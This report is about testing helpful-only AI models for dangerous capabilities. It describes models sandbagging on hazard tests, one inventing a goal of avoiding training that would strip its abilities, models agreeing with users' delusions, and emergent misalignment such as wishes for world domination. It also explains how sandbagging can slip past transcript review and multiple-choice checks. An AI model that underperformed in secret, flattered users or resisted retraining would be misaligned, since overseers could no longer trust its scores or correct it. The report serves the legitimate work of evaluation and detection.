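Anthropic looked for this problem in Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, which it released in June 2026. As in its check of Opus 4.6, it had another Claude model grade transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. A researcher then read the nine rated most suspicious out of 2,440. Eight of the nine were among the 1,700 transcripts from a helpful-only version. In six of these eight, the model considered refusing but decided to make a full effort. In the other two, its reasoning included an intention,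 for safety reasons, not to try too hard on one part of a hazardous task.

Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is about 0.5%, so even if all eight had wrongly received a score of zero, the average would have fallen by only about half a percentage point. The effect on a single test could be larger if most of the eight came from that test. Anthropic concluded that the tendency had probably not affected its results much, because the model's hesitation did not seem to make its work materially worse, the model usually pointed out the weaknesses in its answers, and several of the most important tests involved nothing harmful. The last reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on reading the model's intentions correctly.

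Low scores can also have more ordinary causes. On one of two long virology tasks, helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, although two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out steps the marking guide gave credit for, rather than to a real loss of ability. A reluctant model might also write short answers, so no one could have identified the cause from the score alone.

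For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checked 500 helpful-only transcripts and found no signs of sandbagging. One answer had broken down into gibberish, apparently by accident. This is only weak evidence that the newer model was better. If its true rate had been the same as for Mythos 5, a sample of 500 would still have contained no suspicious cases about 9% of the time:

(1 − 8/1,700)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09

Anthropic also reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, as its predecessor had.

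### Agreement with false statements

Four of the five helpful-only models supported users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that a model trained never to refuse a harmful request may also learn not to question absurd statements. This may not matter on a test of short factual questions, which contain no false claims to agree with. It matters more when people use the model to work on a plan over several hours. If the model accepts a mistaken idea, the plan may fail, and the model will look less useful than it could have been. But participants who rate the model's help may overrate it if it keeps telling them their plan will work.

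Anthropic's biology trials, most of which used helpful-only snapshots, showed similar behaviour. Outside experts who tested Mythos 5 found that it often detected flaws planted in a request but carried it out anyway, without advising them to reconsider. Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and dismiss practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to object caught more of its errors, so a trial may partly measure how well participants can correct the model. Anthropic noted that these problems were not unique to helpful-only versions.

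### Misalignment and regret

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The clearest case was Jinx, which answered open questions by recommending dangerous or criminal acts, expressing a wish for world domination, and occasionally inventing system instructions to ignore human laws. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

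*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a milder form of the problem in a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training. Not all helpful-only models have this problem. Anthropic compared helpful-only Mythos 5 with the final model in about 1,450 simulated investigations each, and the helpful-only version largely kept the final model's very low rates of misaligned action.

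Misalignment could distort a hazard score in either direction. A model that gives reckless advice might appear more dangerous than its knowledge justifies if the grader rates how harmful an answer sounds. A model that pursues its own aims might do the assigned task badly and score too low. Grading answers for correctness reduces the first problem but not the second.

Regret after complying suggests that the training changed less than it seemed to. When researchers questioned Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 about harmful answers they had just given, the models often disowned the answers as inappropriate. Helpful-only Mythos 5 likewise tended to say that an AI should not assist with misuse, and then assisted. This doesn't affect the score in a single-question test, but in a longer conversation the regret might turn into hedging or a late refusal.

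Most of the models also helped with harmful requests even when their system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. They seem to have lost the ability to refuse on instruction, rather than learned to follow whatever instructions they were given.

### Separating the causes

To find out whether the faults come from the training itself, the researchers made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used simple anti-refusal training, fine-tuning the models on compliant answers to harmful requests and rewarding them for complying. They also included mathematics problems to preserve the models' abilities. The resulting models had many of the same faults. They were somewhat misaligned and became more so as training went on. They also agreed with users too readily and very often expressed regret.

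Any fine-tuning might have had side effects, so the researchers repeated the supervised part of the training with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliant answers. These control models still rarely complied with harmful requests, and the researchers saw no egregious misalignment. The content of the compliance data therefore seems to have caused the faults. Different sources of compliant answers also led to different amounts of misalignment.

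Further fine-tuning may make a helpful-only model more misaligned, even when the data is harmless. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning helpful-only GPT-4o further, on harmless human-written data or on examples of gaming a test, raised its misalignment to as much as three times the original level. The paper did not investigate whether other models react the same way. Still, a developer who trains a helpful-only model further to improve its performance on a hazard test should check its behaviour again afterwards.

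### Training a consistent character

The researchers then tried to give the models a coherent character that complies with harmful requests. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and added conversations about it to the training. In a second version of the method, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

Both versions reduced misalignment and regret compared with simple anti-refusal training, and made the models more likely to refuse when a system prompt told them to. Compliance with harmful requests otherwise stayed high. The models still often agreed with delusions, even though part of the training was meant to prevent it.

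The version with synthetic documents produced the most consistent character, but its models also sandbagged significantly more than the safety-trained models or the researchers' other helpful-only models. Sometimes they sandbagged without having been given a goal, and invented one in their reasoning, such as being deployed or avoiding training that would remove their abilities. A model with a more stable character may also pursue goals more persistently, but this is a guess.

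For hazard testing, sandbagging is a worse fault than regret. It lowers the score and can be mistaken for ignorance, whereas an assessor can see regret in a transcript, and regret may not affect the answer. The version without synthetic documents would therefore be the safer choice, even though its character was less consistent.

The researchers also looked for signs that the new character was only hiding the old faults. After answering harmful requests, the models trained on synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned on questions about power, but they were still much less misaligned than other helpful-only models. In one Qwen model, internal signals associated with guilt and desperation were stronger during harmful answers than harmless ones, though negative signals were generally weaker than those associated with calm. This gives little support to the idea that the model was strongly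 reluctant to give the harmful answers.

Asking a model what kind of model it is would be a poor test, because even after the more thorough character training, the models often described themselves as trained to be harmless.

### Counting refusals and estimating what they hide

An assessor counting refusals on the hazard test itself has to read whole answers, because the opening words of newer models do not always show whether the model will refuse. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) points out that Qwen 3 starts its reasoning the same way whether or not it goes on to refuse. Answers that comply but contain nothing useful are harder still to classify, even for people.

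Here is an invented example. A helpful-only model takes a test of 100 questions, refuses 20, answers 60 correctly and gets the other 20 wrong:

Refusals counted as errors: 60 / 100 = 60%

Refusals left out: 60 / 80 = 75%

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring refusals. Counting them as zero measures the model as its users would find it, while leaving them out measures how the model performs when it does the task. The public will never use a helpful-only model, so the second figure is more relevant to a hazard assessment.

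However, 75% is the accuracy on the questions that the model answered, and the 20 it refused may be different. Refusals often cluster. In *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to delusions and related behaviour, models refused 5.4% of the time overall but 18.4% of the time in one category. Suppose that all 20 refusals in the invented example fell among the openly hazardous questions:

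| Type of question | Asked | Refused | Correct | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General background | 50 | 0 | 45 | 90% |
| Openly hazardous | 50 | 20 | 15 | 50% |

The overall accuracy on answered questions is still 75%, but 50% is now a better guess for the refused ones, which would give the model 10 of the 20 right and a total of 70%. Even this estimate assumes that the refused hazardous questions are as hard as the answered ones. The true total could be anywhere from 60%, if the model knew none of the refused answers, to 80%, if it refused the questions it knew best.

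Without further evidence, the assessor can therefore say only that the model knows the answers to between 60% and 80% of the questions, assuming it made a full effort on those it answered and did not guess. If a safety threshold lies within that range, the assessor needs answers to the refused questions, for instance from another snapshot.

### Comparing versions and testing for underperformance

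An assessor should also compare the helpful-only and safety-trained versions on harmless tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Anthropic expected the helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 to have broadly the same risk-relevant capabilities as the final model, but it did not directly compare the two. The assumption may well be right, but a comparison could have supported it with fairly little effort.

Comparing several snapshots can expose a fault in one of them. If a helpful-only snapshot matches nearby snapshots on ordinary biology questions but scores well below them on hazardous ones, the cause is more likely to be refusals or sandbagging than a lack of general ability. Anthropic's transcript check for Opus 4.6 also covered two partly trained snapshots, according to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

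Reading transcripts catches a model that reveals its intention to do badly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic assumes that a sandbagging model would probably reveal this in its reasoning at least once. Mowshowitz doubts that this will hold for later models, and Anthropic's study of Mythos 5.1's activations gives this doubt some support. Using a tool that translates activations into text, the company found cases in which the model's activations seemed to represent an important caveat that its answer left out. The transcripts came mostly from an early snapshot, and Anthropic had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common this is.

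A more controlled test compares the same model under two conditions. In *Propensities Please* (2026), models first answered questions in a plain setting. They were then given the questions they had got right and told that this was a dangerous-capability test. An answer counted as sandbagging only if it was wrong and a judge model concluded from the full transcript that the error was deliberate. The judge model is needed because some answers will change by chance. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time will miss about a tenth of the selected questions on a second attempt, even if it tries equally hard. The researchers excluded attempts without an answer, so an assessor who uses this design has to count refusals separately.

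Multiple-choice scores can occasionally reveal sandbagging without a transcript. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

On a test of 100 four-option questions, a score of 12 would be three standard deviations below the 25 expected from guessing, which suggests that the model recognised correct answers and avoided them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions instead. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, always choosing the same letter gives a score of about 25%, the same as guessing. A model could also sandbag by lowering its score from 80% to 50%, which is still well above chance.

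A developer with access to the weights can also add small random changes to them, which should normally leave a model's score unchanged or lower it. But *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) cites work by Tice and colleagues in which these changes sometimes raised the scores of models that had been prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, perhaps because they disrupted the sandbagging more than the underlying ability. An unexpected improvement is therefore a reason to distrust the original score. A lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that the score was accurate, because researchers made those models sandbag, and a model that learned to sandbag in some other way might react differently.
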